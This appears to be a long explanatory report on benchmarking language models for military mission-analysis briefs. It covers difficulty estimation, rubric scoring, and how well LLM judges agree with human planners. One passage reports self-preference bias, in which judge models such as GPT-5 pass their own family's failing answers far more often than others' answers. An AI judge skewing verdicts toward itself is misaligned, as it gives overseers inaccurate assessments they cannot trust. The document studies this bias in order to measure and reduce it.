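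These errors don't cancel out. Some tasks rank among the longest only because their recorded times are too high. If a ten-hour task has a recorded time of 30 hours, a model that solves it gets credit for 30 hours, which raises the 50% horizon of the strongest models. Errors in the other direction lower the 80% horizon, because a model that fails a long task with too short a recorded time seems to have failed an easy one. METR's rough correction would raise 80% horizons by about 20% and cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the cut could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

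The shape of the fitted curve causes another distortion. Claude Opus 4.6 failed a few tasks that should have been very easy, which made the curve slope more gently and reach 50% at a longer task length. When the METR analyst changed all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the curve became steeper. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

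METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its times. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included them in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any single horizon, because an error that affects all models alike barely changes the rate of growth. This is little help to an evaluator who wants a difficulty for each subtask, since that depends on the individual times.

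Nguyen and Fithian tested the scale's underlying assumption that tasks get steadily harder for models as human time grows. They used the results of 26 AI models to estimate each task's difficulty for the models, then compared it with human time. The two rose together over most of the range, but difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If this also holds outside software, human time would be little use for ranking short subtasks, which may include many of the items in a planning rubric.

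### Learning difficulty from the results

Nguyen and Fithian's estimates come from item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing. These methods estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, the probability that a model passes a subtask is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty}))}.$$

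METR's curve has the same form, with $\beta \ln h$ as the ability and $\beta \ln t$ as the difficulty. METR gets the difficulty from human completion times instead of estimating it from the results, as is usual in item response theory.

This example uses invented values for two models and three subtasks from Gulf Guardian. Model A has an ability of 1 and Model B has an ability of 0.

| Subtask | Difficulty | Model A passes | Model B passes |
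|---|---|---|---|
| Report the no-fly zone | −1 | 88% | 73% |
| Ask whether the *Nimitz* group will be available | 0 | 73% | 50% |
| Bring out the tension between protecting civilians and planning for regime change | 2 | 27% | 12% |

For Model A on the first subtask, ability minus difficulty is 2, and $1/(1 + e^{-2})$ is 0.88. Over many briefs, Model A would pass an average of 1.88 of the three subtasks and Model B 1.35.

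In practice, the evaluator estimates the difficulties from the pass rates. The logarithm of the odds of passing, $\ln(P/(1-P))$, equals ability minus difficulty. Model A's pass rates of 88% on the first subtask and 27% on the last give about 2 and −1, so the last subtask is 3 units harder. Model B's 73% and 12% give about 1 and −2, also a gap of 3. The method relies on this agreement, because it lets the evaluator compare models that attempted different subtasks. Only the gaps have meaning, since adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted pass rates unchanged. The evaluator therefore has to fix a zero point, for instance by setting the average difficulty to zero.

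Real models may not agree this closely. If Model B were weak at finding facts but good at inference, its gap might be 1 instead of 3, and no single set of difficulties would fit both models. There is some reason to expect such differences. On MA-Bench, GPT-6 Astra made the fewest listed mistakes but ranked fifth overall, so avoiding mistakes and covering the necessary points seem to be partly separate abilities. An evaluator can fit the formula separately to each kind of subtask, but each fit then uses fewer results.

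The formula also cannot give a finite difficulty for a subtask that every model passes in every run, because the fit keeps improving as the estimated difficulty falls. The evaluator learns only that the subtask was too easy for these models. Similarly, if every model fails in every run, the fit keeps improving as the estimated difficulty rises.

### When the tested models set the difficulty

Rating difficulty by the results of the models under test can go wrong, as a study of web agents (language models that operate a browser) shows. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) examined whether writing a plan first helps an agent with difficult tasks. They had an agent attempt 381 tasks from WebArena, a set of imitation websites for testing such agents, without a separate plan. The agent attempted each task five times with each of five language models, for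 a total of 25 attempts per task. A task counted as easy if all 25 attempts succeeded and as hard if none did. This gave 14 easy tasks, 158 hard ones and 209 in between.

Zambrano and colleagues then added planning to three of the same five models and ran them on the 158 hard tasks. Of these tasks, 45 were solved by at least one of the arrangements. The researchers attribute every success to planning, because the agent without planning had never solved any of the tasks.

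That conclusion is too strong. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt, with or without planning. It will fail 25 times in a row with probability $0.99^{25}$, or 78%, so the task will probably be labelled hard. The later experiments covered 39 combinations of models and plan formats with five runs each, or 195 attempts per task. The chance of at least one success is then $1 - 0.99^{195}$, or 86%. Many such tasks would seem to become solvable even if planning did nothing. The best single combination solved about 17 of the 158 tasks at least once in five runs. Planning may well have helped there, but the researchers would have had to run the original agent again on the same hard tasks to find out how much.

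The circularity also makes comparisons between models unfair. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of passing each of 100 subtasks. An evaluator runs the first model once and labels as hard the roughly 50 subtasks that the model fails. The first model's score on the hard subtasks in that run is zero by definition, while the second model will pass about 25 of them. The second model therefore looks far better at hard subtasks, although the two are equally capable.

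To avoid this, the evaluator can use one set of runs to assign the difficulties and new runs to score the models. Assigning difficulties with models outside the comparison is safer still. Even then, "hard" means hard for those models with those tools, so the evaluator should publish their names and settings next to the label. Kwa and colleagues point out that keeping only the questions current models fail also biases comparisons with people, because it removes the tasks models do well while keeping those people do well.

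### What the grounding tiers label

MA-Bench's grounding tiers depend on neither human times nor model results, because experts assign them when they write the items.

| Tier | Example |
|---|---|
| 1 (stated in one document) | Does the brief report the no-fly zone and the president's warning of a forceful response? (Gulf Guardian) |
| 2 (assembled from several facts) | Does the brief treat the attribution to an Iranian proxy as confirmed, when it is an assessment with moderate confidence? (Jagged Anvil; a negative item, so "yes" costs marks) |
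| 3 (inferred) | Does the brief bring out the tension between protecting civilians now and planning for regime change, which still awaits a decision? (Gulf Guardian) |

The examples show that the boundaries between tiers are open to dispute. The intelligence summary alone settles the Jagged Anvil item, so it arguably belongs in Tier 1. The Tier 3 example is more doubtful, because a brief must explain that the two efforts have to be separate and be seen as separate, which a document given to every model already states. A model still has to present this as a tension, but it could earn much of the credit by repeating a sentence from that document.

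A tier is therefore a prediction about difficulty that has to be checked against results. The positive items fit the prediction on average, with the pass rate falling from 58% in Tier 1 to 33% in Tier 3. The negative items show the opposite pattern, with models making the listed mistake in 35% of Tier 1 cases and 21% of Tier 3 cases. The Tier 1 figure comes from only seven negative items, so it is uncertain. Models also pass a negative item if they leave its subject out, since a brief that never mentions who carried out the attack cannot overstate the evidence. They may therefore make fewer mistakes in Tier 3 because they attempt fewer of the inferences.

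Averages also hide large differences in difficulty within a tier. A stated fact can be hard to find if it appears only in one row of a table in a long annex, and some inferences are obvious to anyone who has read the news. The experts should therefore recheck any item whose results contradict its tier. A Tier 3 item that nearly every model passes may have its answer somewhere in the packet after all, and a Tier 1 item that nearly every model fails may be badly worded.

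### Why human time is a poor guide to judgement

Working time is a sensible measure of difficulty for tasks that people finish by putting in more work. It suits tasks that need judgement less well, because people often notice the important consideration quickly or not at all. An experienced planner might need a minute to notice that planning for regime change could drive away the partner governments that the protective operation needs, while an officer without that experience could reread the packet for days and miss it.

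METR's way of calculating human time would hide this difference. Suppose that an expert makes the connection in one minute, and that one of ten novices makes it in 20 minutes while the other nine never do. The geometric mean of the two successes is about four and a half minutes, so the task would appear easier than fixing a small bug. The nine failures would not count. METR leaves out failures because people often failed its tasks for reasons that had nothing to do with difficulty. Kwa and colleagues recorded 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and only 286 succeeded. For a judgement, though, the failures are the best evidence of how hard it is.

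It is also unclear what an evaluator would time. The planner in this example may have spent two days reading the packet before the minute of insight. That reading also helped with every other item in the rubric, so there is no natural way to divide the time among the items.

METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks are limited evidence, but the same update reported the week-long horizon for software, so we can infer little about a model's judgement from the hours it can manage on checkable work.

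For a step that depends heavily on judgement, the share of people who succeed is more informative than the time they take. An evaluator could give the packet to a group of experienced planners and a group of junior officers, with the same number of days for each, and count how many in each group make the judgement without a hint. If nine in ten of the planners make it and one in ten of the juniors do, the item needs expertise. If both groups do equally well, it probably needs only careful reading, whatever its tier.

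## Scoring subtasks and checking the scorer

An evaluator can use a subtask's difficulty to estimate how likely a model is to fail it, but not how much the failure would matter. To turn a brief into a score, the evaluator also needs a weight for every item and a grader whose verdicts other people can trust.

### Weights and negative items

A brief either passes or fails each MA-Bench item. The experts label each item's severity when they write it, and this label determines the item's weight.

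| Severity | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +9 | Without it, the analysis breaks down |
| Important | +5 | Without it, the analysis is much weaker |
| Slightly important | +2 | A useful nuance |
| Detrimental | −5 | A mistake that the staff can recover from |
| Critically detrimental | −9 | A mistake that partial credit must not offset |

Let $P$ be the positive items, $N$ the negative items and $w_i$ the weight of item $i$. The score is

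$$S = \frac{\sum_{i \in P} w_i p_i - \sum_{j \in N} |w_j| m_j}{\sum_{i \in P} w_i},$$

where $p_i$ is 1 if the brief satisfies positive item $i$, $m_j$ is 1 if it makes mistake $j$, and both are otherwise 0. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give an example with four items weighted +9, +5, +2 and −9. The positive weights add up to 16.

| What the brief does | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the +9 and +5 items and avoids the mistake | 14/16 | 0.875 |
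| Satisfies all three positive items but makes the mistake | (16 − 9)/16 | 0.44 |
| Satisfies nothing and makes the mistake | −9/16 | −0.56 |

A blank page gets a weighted score of 0. The benchmark also reports the unweighted share of items that a brief gets right, which counts avoiding a listed mistake as right. A blank page would get 157 of the 1,257 items (12%) right on this measure. The two measures rank the twenty models almost identically (rank correlation 0.99), so the exact weights hardly matter for comparing models.

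The penalties are milder than their labels suggest, which matters most to someone reading a single score. Across all ten rubrics, the positive weights add up to 7,196 and the penalties to 1,085. If the ten were one rubric, a brief that met every requirement but contained every listed mistake would still score 0.85. Meeting one critically important item also cancels out one critically detrimental mistake, which the definition of "critically detrimental" is supposed to rule out. An evaluator who takes that definition literally needs a veto, such as a cap on the score of any brief that contains such a mistake. MA-Bench's formula has no veto, but the benchmark reports the number of these mistakes separately, and a commander should read that number alongside the total.

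### Partial credit and a floor at zero

MA-Bench gives no partial credit within an item. If it gave half marks for vague answers such as "willing regional partners", a brief with 100 vague answers would score the same as one that fully met 50 equally weighted requirements, even though a staff could work from the 50 full answers and would have to redo all the vague ones.

The strict rule heavily penalizes near misses, such as a brief that names six of the seven partner governments. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit instead. This OpenAI benchmark tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. Its requirements form a tree. The grader passes or fails each of the 8,316 lowest-level requirements, and each higher requirement gets the weighted average of the ones beneath it. Splitting a requirement therefore doesn't increase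 its weight. If the seven governments and the UN refugee agency became eight equal parts of one item with a weight of 5, a brief that named six of the eight would earn 3.75 points.

The averages can also mislead. PaperBench gives credit for writing the right code, for running it and for matching the paper's results. An agent built on OpenAI's o1 model scored 24.4% overall, nearly all of it for its code, but 0.0% for matching results.

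A floor at zero would also give the brief that scored −0.56 the same score as a blank page, although the brief could do a staff real harm. The result also depends on when the evaluator applies the floor. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) tests models on legal and financial questions with criteria weighted from −10 to +10. It averages a model's scores over all the questions, then sets the average to zero if it is negative. Two briefs scoring 0.875 and −0.56 would average 0.16. Raising the negative score to zero before averaging would give 0.44, the same as if the brief with the grave mistake had been blank.

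To compare categories of criteria, Akyürek and colleagues rescale the score so that the worst possible answer gets 0 and the best gets 1. This works even for a category that has only negative items, where the ordinary formula would divide by zero. But a blank page then gets credit for every mistake it doesn't contain, so it would score 9/25, or 0.36, on the four items above.

### A judge that never sees the packet

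Starace and colleagues found that an expert could take tens of hours to grade one attempt at reproducing a paper, while their judge model did it for about $66. MA-Bench's judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, receives the brief and the whole rubric, which gives the correct answer, pass condition and fail condition for every item. In a single response, it lists the items that the brief fails, each with a reason and either a quotation or a note of what is absent. Items it doesn't list count as passes.

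On a negative item, "pass" means the mistake is present, so if the judge overlooks an item, the brief gains marks when the item is positive and loses them when it is negative. The grading program therefore rejects malformed or cut-off responses and requests new ones.

The judge never receives the packet, so it cannot replace the experts' reading of the crisis with its own or fill gaps in the brief. For example, Claude Opus 5 cited the table of partner governments three times without naming any of the governments, and a grader with the table might have given it credit anyway. A smaller advantage is lower cost, since the packets are long.

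The drawback is that the judge cannot notice an invented fact unless a rubric item names it. Suppose a brief on Gulf Guardian states that Mexico has offered two frigates. The packet contains no such offer, but the brief would lose no points, and the staff might plan around ships that were never offered. The model's instructions forbid unsupported information, but apart from the listed mistakes, the scoring does little to enforce this. The judge would also miss a wrong paragraph number in a citation. PaperBench's judge, by contrast, reads the paper that the agent is trying to reproduce. For planning, an evaluator could separately check the brief's factual statements against the packet and report the result next to the rubric score.

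### Measuring agreement with kappa

To find out whether the judge applies the rubric properly, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had four trained military planners grade the same 190 verdicts, made up of ten briefs with nineteen items each. The planners saw what the judge sees, so they did not have the packet either. They split two against two on 26 verdicts, which left 164 with a majority. The published percentages imply these counts:

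| | Judge: fail | Judge: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners' majority: fail | 83 | 25 | 108 |
| Planners' majority: pass | 11 | 45 | 56 |
| Total | 94 | 70 | 164 |

The judge agreed with the majority on 128 of the 164 verdicts, or 78%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If the judge had handed out its 94 fails and 70 passes at random, the expected agreement would be

$$\frac{108}{164} \times \frac{94}{164} + \frac{56}{164} \times \frac{70}{164} = 0.52.$$

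Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the graders actually fill:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.78 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.54.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The four planners scored 0.42 on a version of kappa for more than two graders, and pairs of planners ranged from 0.30 to 0.60. So even trained planners often disagree about whether a brief meets a written requirement.

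### Where the judge and the planners part ways

Agreement was about the same for stated, assembled and inferred answers, at 0.53, 0.56 and 0.51. This is reassuring, but it is limited evidence about judgement, because the rubric supplies the answer even for a Tier 3 item. The judge and the planners only had to recognise the inference in the brief, which is much easier than making it from the packet.

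The differences by severity are larger:

| Severity | Verdicts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | 51 | 0.49 |
| Important | 47 | 0.65 |
| Slightly important | 24 | 0.83 |
| Detrimental | 20 | 0.37 |
| Critically detrimental | 22 | 0.21 |

Within both the positive and the negative items, the judge and the planners agreed least on those with the heaviest weight. This is a concern for the score, although the samples are small.

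On the positive items, at least, the judge passed 12 that the planners failed and failed 10 that they passed, so the disagreements nearly cancel out. A model's overall pass rate may therefore be about right even though the judge and the planners disagree on 18% of the individual verdicts. This does not help an officer who uses individual verdicts to decide which parts of a brief to redo.

The negative items show no such balance. The planners' majority found a critically detrimental mistake in 2 of 22 cases, while the judge found it in those 2 and in 8 more. Raw agreement would be a poor measure here, because a judge that never found a mistake would agree with the planners 91% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

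The judge found more grave mistakes than the planners did, but the planners may have marked some items incorrectly. In their notes, they blame the confusing convention that a "pass" on a negative item is a bad result. Thirteen items were also worded the opposite way until Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues corrected them after the study. Until planners grade the corrected items, nobody can tell how much of the gap is a real difference of opinion. Published figures for how often models make the listed mistakes have the same uncertainty.

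### How the judge qualified

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues set two conditions for a judge. Its kappa with the planners' majority had to be at least the planners' average kappa with one another, which was 0.43. Its F1 score for failures, which falls with both missed failures and false alarms, had to reach 0.80. With the counts above, F1 is

$$\frac{2 \times 83}{2 \times 83 + 25 + 11} = 0.82.$$

GPT-5.6 met both conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly missed both, with a kappa of 0.427 and an F1 of 0.78. Claude Opus 5 reached only 0.34 and 0.66.

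The first condition is easier to meet than it looks. A majority smooths out the quirks of individual planners, and the comparison drops the 26 verdicts on which the planners were evenly split, which are probably the hardest. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that judge models generally agree better with people where the people agree with each other. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also made two fairer comparisons. The judge's average kappa with individual planners was 0.40, against 0.43 among the planners. When they left out each planner in turn, the judge's kappa with the majority of the other three was 0.46, against 0.52 for the omitted planner. So the judge looks like a slightly weaker grader than a typical planner, although 190 verdicts are too few to be sure of such a small difference.

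The researchers also used these verdicts to choose the judge's prompt. The stricter of two versions reached a kappa of 0.54, and the softer one 0.46. The stricter version also scored higher on a half of the items chosen in advance, 0.61 to 0.52, so its lead is probably real. But when the best of several candidates is chosen, some of its lead is usually luck, so a fresh set of verdicts would probably give a kappa somewhat below 0.54. As with difficulty ratings, the remedy is to choose on one sample and report the result on another.

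*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a different rule for accepting a judge. Three senior physicians who had not written the rubric graded 159 items. The judge qualified if its score was no lower than the bottom quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. Using graders who had no part in the rubric is a good idea. The confidence-interval option is a worse one, because a smaller sample widens the interval and makes it easier for a mediocre judge to qualify.

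### Other judges and self-preference

A single judge might favour some models for reasons unrelated to planning, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro regrade every brief. Its verdicts matched GPT-5.6's in 84% of about 132,000 cases, and it ranked the models in nearly the same order. Claude Opus 5 regraded a smaller set of 216 briefs from ten models, and its ranking was also largely the same.

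The scores themselves depend more on the judge. On those 216 briefs, Claude Opus 5 scored every model 0.06 to 0.12 higher than GPT-5.6 did. Five of the ten models scored above 0.5 with GPT-5.6 as the judge, and seven did with Claude. A claim that a model has passed a fixed threshold is therefore incomplete without the judge's name.

Agreement between judges is also weaker evidence than it appears. Claude Opus 5 agreed with GPT-5.6 at a kappa of 0.61, but with the planners at only 0.34. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether making judges agree more with each other also makes them agree more with people. They had five judges from three companies grade the same material, then had Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five, rewrite the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. For news summaries, the judges then agreed with each other more, but their agreement with human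 experts did not detectably change. For medical conversations, neither kind of agreement improved. An evaluator who keeps rewording rubric items until several judges agree may only be getting them to make the same errors.

How closely LLM judges agree with people also depends on what they are rating. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges' agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. The judges reached 88% of the human level when rating the quality of answers about culture, but only 58% and 66% on two more subjective rubrics.

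Self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own model family, should be tested separately. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used coding and instruction-following tasks that a program can check, and measured how often a judge passed an answer that had failed the check. In the worst case, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to do this for its own code as for code by unrelated models. On medical conversations, where the reference was a majority vote of five models, GPT-5's scores favored its own answers by more than 4 points out of 100. Some judges showed no such bias, and Meta's Llama models tended to score their own medical answers more harshly. Using a panel of judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. Negative items increased the bias, which is a concern for MA-Bench because its judge is already least reliable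 on those items.

MA-Bench's own test checks whether judges favour their own company's models by comparing the scores of two judges. GPT-5.6 scored the three OpenAI models an average of 0.104 lower than Claude Opus 5 did, and the seven other models 0.088 lower. The difference of −0.016 means that GPT-5.6 was, if anything, slightly harder on its own family relative to Claude. Across all pairs of judges, this difference ranged from −0.029 to +0.005, which is good evidence against a large bias towards one company's models. The test cannot rule out a preference that all three judges share, such as one for the way language models tend to write, because subtracting one judge's scores from another's cancels it out.

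### How other benchmarks checked their graders

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has the largest check of this kind. PRBench and PaperBench used much smaller samples. HealthBench's judge marks answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes and reanalyses the data. In the table, macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".

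| Benchmark | Human grades | People with each other | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MA-Bench | Four planners, 190 verdicts | Kappa 0.42 | Kappa 0.54 with the majority, 0.40 with individuals |
| HealthBench | 186 physicians, 60,896 grades | 55% to 75% agreement | 55% to 75% agreement, macro F1 0.71 |
| PRBench | Two experts on each of 101 tasks | Kappa 0.59, macro F1 0.81 | Kappa 0.60, macro F1 0.80 |
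| PaperBench | Partial reproductions of five papers | No comparison; the human grades count as correct | Macro F1 0.83 |

The planners agreed less than the lawyers and finance experts did, and slightly less than the two physicians in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, who reached a kappa of 0.51. The benchmarks differ too much for a precise ranking, but planning rubrics seem to be among the harder ones to agree on.

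HealthBench's result held up when *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reran the check on a sample and got 0.707, against the published 0.709. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Google's Gemma-4-31B reached 0.698 on the same data, while individual physicians scored 0.672 against their colleagues. However, the physicians' grades cover only 34 criteria that many conversations share, while most of HealthBench's criteria apply to a single conversation. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma was stricter than HealthBench's usual judge on the shared criteria but more lenient on the specific ones, so a check on one kind of item may not apply to another. MA-Bench's planners graded items of every tier and severity, which makes their sample more representative, though much smaller.

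Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the causes of disagreement. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases, and differences in how strict they were explained very little of this. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. If planners are similar, clearer items or access to the packet might reduce their disagreement, which would be easy to test.

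PaperBench's judge scored 0.94 on whether the results matched the paper, but 0.72 on whether the code was a correct implementation, which requires more interpretation. The overall figure does not show this weakness. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is less accurate than an expert.

### A faithful judge can apply a poor rubric

All these checks test whether the judge applies the rubric as experts would, but not whether the rubric measures good planning. If the experts had written a rubric that rewarded a brief for each country it named, the planners and the judge could still apply it with a kappa close to 1, and a brief that only listed countries would get the best score.

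PRBench comes closer to testing the rubric itself. For each task, experts who had not written it reviewed the criteria and agreed 93.9% of the time that a criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed. Planners also reviewed the MA-Bench rubrics before the researchers froze them. Such reviews can remove bad criteria, but reviewers given a ready-made list may not notice missing ones.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues accept that their expert study leaves this question open. They suggest that experts read the packets and rate whole briefs, to see whether the ratings rise with the scores, and that planners write some briefs for comparison. The judge would need a new check before grading the planners' briefs, because MA-Bench's planners checked it only on briefs written by models, and nobody knows whether it would grade a human planner's brief fairly. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of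 legal reasoning in German law, one judge was good enough to replace a human reviewer on answers written by people, but not on answers written by models when a single expert's grades served as the reference.

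## Measuring the steps that need judgement

A rubric's total score combines items that need only careful reading with items that need judgement, even when a judge model applies the rubric reliably. To measure the tested model's judgement, an evaluator has to score the judgement items separately and make sure that neither the prompt nor the rubric supplied the judgement being tested.

### How to recognise a judgement-heavy step

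A judgement-heavy step requires an inference on which competent experts may differ, and its consequences show only later. One example is ranking the commander's open questions in Gulf Guardian, which no document does. One planner might put the availability of the *Nimitz* group first, while another might choose the partners' consent. If the staff ranks the questions badly, it finds out only when a decision is due and the information is missing.

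Some inferences need little judgement. For example, a packet may not give the sailing time to the Cuban coast, but a planner can calculate it from distance and speed, and if two planners get different answers, one of them has made a mistake. MA-Bench's Tier 3 label covers both these inferences and those that need judgement, because it records only that the planner must infer the answer. To separate them, an evaluator can have two planners answer an item independently and then read each other's reasons. The item tests reading or arithmetic if one planner concedes an error, and judgement if both still think both answers are sound.

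These steps are hard to grade because their consequences appear later. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned research ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after they were carried out. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more on every measure, and on many measures the experts' ideas then scored higher. A mission analysis brief resembles an idea that nobody has carried out yet, so its graders may also miss weaknesses that appear only in execution.

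### Where the models fail in MA-Bench

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues pooled 540 briefs from sixteen of their twenty models. The models passed 58.1% of the positive items whose answers were stated in one document, 49.0% of those they had to assemble from several facts, and 33.4% of those they had to infer. The order was the same for every model. Inferred items make up 38% of the positive items but nearly half of the failures.

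The results also vary widely between the twelve headings:

| Heading | Positive items passed | Listed mistakes made |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints and restraints | 72% | 21% |
| Higher mission and intent | 66% | 22% |
| Restated mission | 55% | 25% |
| Known facts | 49% | 44% |
| Operational environment and threat | 48% | 27% |
| Risk | 46% | 24% |
| Assumptions | 42% | 29% |
| Specified, implied and essential tasks | 42% | 22% |
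| Forces and resources | 41% | 28% |
| Objectives and criteria for comparing courses of action | 39% | 37% |
| Decision points and places to watch | 38% | 59% (one item) |
| Commander's information requirements | 31% | 15% (two items) |

The models did best where they could carry a statement over from the orders, and worst where they had to work out which decisions lay ahead. The 3,000-word limit explains little of this difference. The evaluators cut 255 briefs at that limit, which could have removed the later headings, but the 285 briefs within it did no better, passing 28% of the items on information requirements and 36% of those on decision points. More computing time also helped little, since raising the reasoning effort of five models from low to high moved no score by more than 0.08 and lowered some.

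The models made the listed mistakes on 44% of opportunities under "Known facts", the heading that sounds as if it needs the least judgement. One such mistake was treating an unconfirmed report as a fact. Deciding whether a report belongs on the list of facts requires weighing the evidence for it.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues classified the models' failures by searching for keywords in the judge's reasons. They classed 60.2% of the failed positive items as omissions, 8.2% as incomplete and fewer than 2% as incorrect or unsupported, and could not classify another 28% this way. Omissions were the largest group in every tier, at 67% for stated answers and 60% for inferred ones. These categories are too coarse to diagnose failures of judgement, because "omission" covers both a brief that never mentions a subject and one that has all the facts but doesn't connect them.

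Across all headings, the models made a listed mistake on 27% of opportunities, or about four mistakes per brief, two of them critically detrimental. The 27% is less certain than the pass rates because the judge and the planners agreed least on negative items.

### A brief with every fact and no inference

The Claude Opus 5 brief that left out the partner governments also failed a critically important Tier 3 item, which asks how protecting civilians will weaken the Cuban centre of gravity, the military term for the source of an opponent's strength. Judging by the reasons for the verdict, a planner would have to reason roughly as follows:

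1. The regime keeps its hold partly by coercing the population and partly by blaming others for the killings.
2. A force that protects civilians makes coercion harder.
3. Evidence about the killings makes the regime's story harder to believe.
4. Protecting civilians therefore weakens the regime, as well as saving lives.

The brief included the necessary facts in separate sections but not the conclusion that follows from them, so it lost the item's nine points. A staff working from it might treat its call to release evidence as publicity and leave it to the press office, when the release should be part of the main effort.

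Claude Opus 5 may have been able to make the connection despite failing the item. It may have left the connection out because it seemed too obvious to write down, or because it ran out of room. Of its 30 briefs, 27 exceeded the word limit, and it scored higher than any other model when the researchers removed the limit. Asking the model directly whether protecting civilians weakens the regime would give away the connection that the item is meant to test.

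### When the prompt supplies the framing

MA-Bench gives the model the twelve headings and also instructs it to tie each information requirement to the decision it supports, separate assumptions sharply from facts, and name the decision on which the operation depends. The model therefore does not have to notice by itself that there is such a decision. Every run used the same instructions apart from the length limit, so the results cannot show how much the instructions helped. Even with this help, information requirements were the hardest heading for the models.

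Other tests suggest that such help can matter a great deal. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) gave models science questions that contained a fault. In a question about cards, many models calculated 543 − 561 + 111 = 93 without checking whether the numbers made sense. Models found far more faults when the prompt hinted that there might be one, and more still when it asked directly. Many of them therefore had the necessary knowledge but did not use it until prompted.

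*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models notice the problem without a hint. Its 223 tasks come mostly from real professional incidents. In one, a buyer offers to take over a company, sets a 48-hour deadline and demands 60 days of exclusive talks. Models tend to calculate what the company is worth. An expert would first ask why the buyer is in a hurry, since the terms suggest that the buyer thinks the company is underpriced.

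Each task has five mandatory criteria, most of them on recognising the problem. A response that fails any of them scores zero, and the rest score

$$0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i,$$

where $g$ and $i$ are the shares of two sets of lesser criteria that the response meets. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed all five mandatory criteria on 27.9% of the tasks. On the tasks where it scored zero, it still met about 60% of the criteria in the first of the lesser sets. An ordinary average would have given these responses a respectable score for good work on the wrong problem.

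The pass rate is low partly because a model must meet all five mandatory criteria to pass a task. A model that met each criterion 77.5% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only $0.775^5$, or 28%, of the tasks. Maloo also acknowledges that nobody ran the same tasks with a hint. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether a model failed because it missed the problem or whether it could not have solved it anyway.

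### The same tasks with and without the steps

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, made such a comparison with 40 tasks from professional security competitions, in which contestants have to recover a hidden string. In unguided runs, the model received only the task. In guided runs, it answered a series of questions that led up to the same string. These are the results of single attempts by four of the eight models, all of them now long out of date:

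| Model | Whole tasks solved, unguided | Whole tasks solved, guided | Subtasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

One task is worth 2.5 points, so the largest change, Llama's, is only three tasks. Together, the eight models solved 31 of 320 tasks unguided and 35 guided. Part of this small gain may come from the turn limits, which were 15 turns for an unguided task and five for each subtask of a guided one.

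In newer studies, the effect ranges from none to very large. *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on simulated household tasks such as heating or cleaning an object. Written procedures raised its success rate from 15.7% to 66.4%. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave models the complete sequence of actions needed to fix a customer's phone problem, so the models only had to guide the customer through it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both did better, and o4-mini gained more.

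By contrast, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, found almost no overall benefit from giving phone-operating agents a list of sub-goals. Success rose by 3.2 points in five categories of app and fell by 3.5 points in the other five. The list described what to do, but not where to find the button in an unfamiliar app. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports a similar result for factual questions that people had broken into steps and checked, because breaking up a question doesn't supply a fact the model lacks.

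Supplying the steps seems to help when a model can carry them out but would not have found them, and to do little when the steps themselves are hard. It probably helps with the inferences in a mission analysis, where the hard part is often seeing that a question needs asking.

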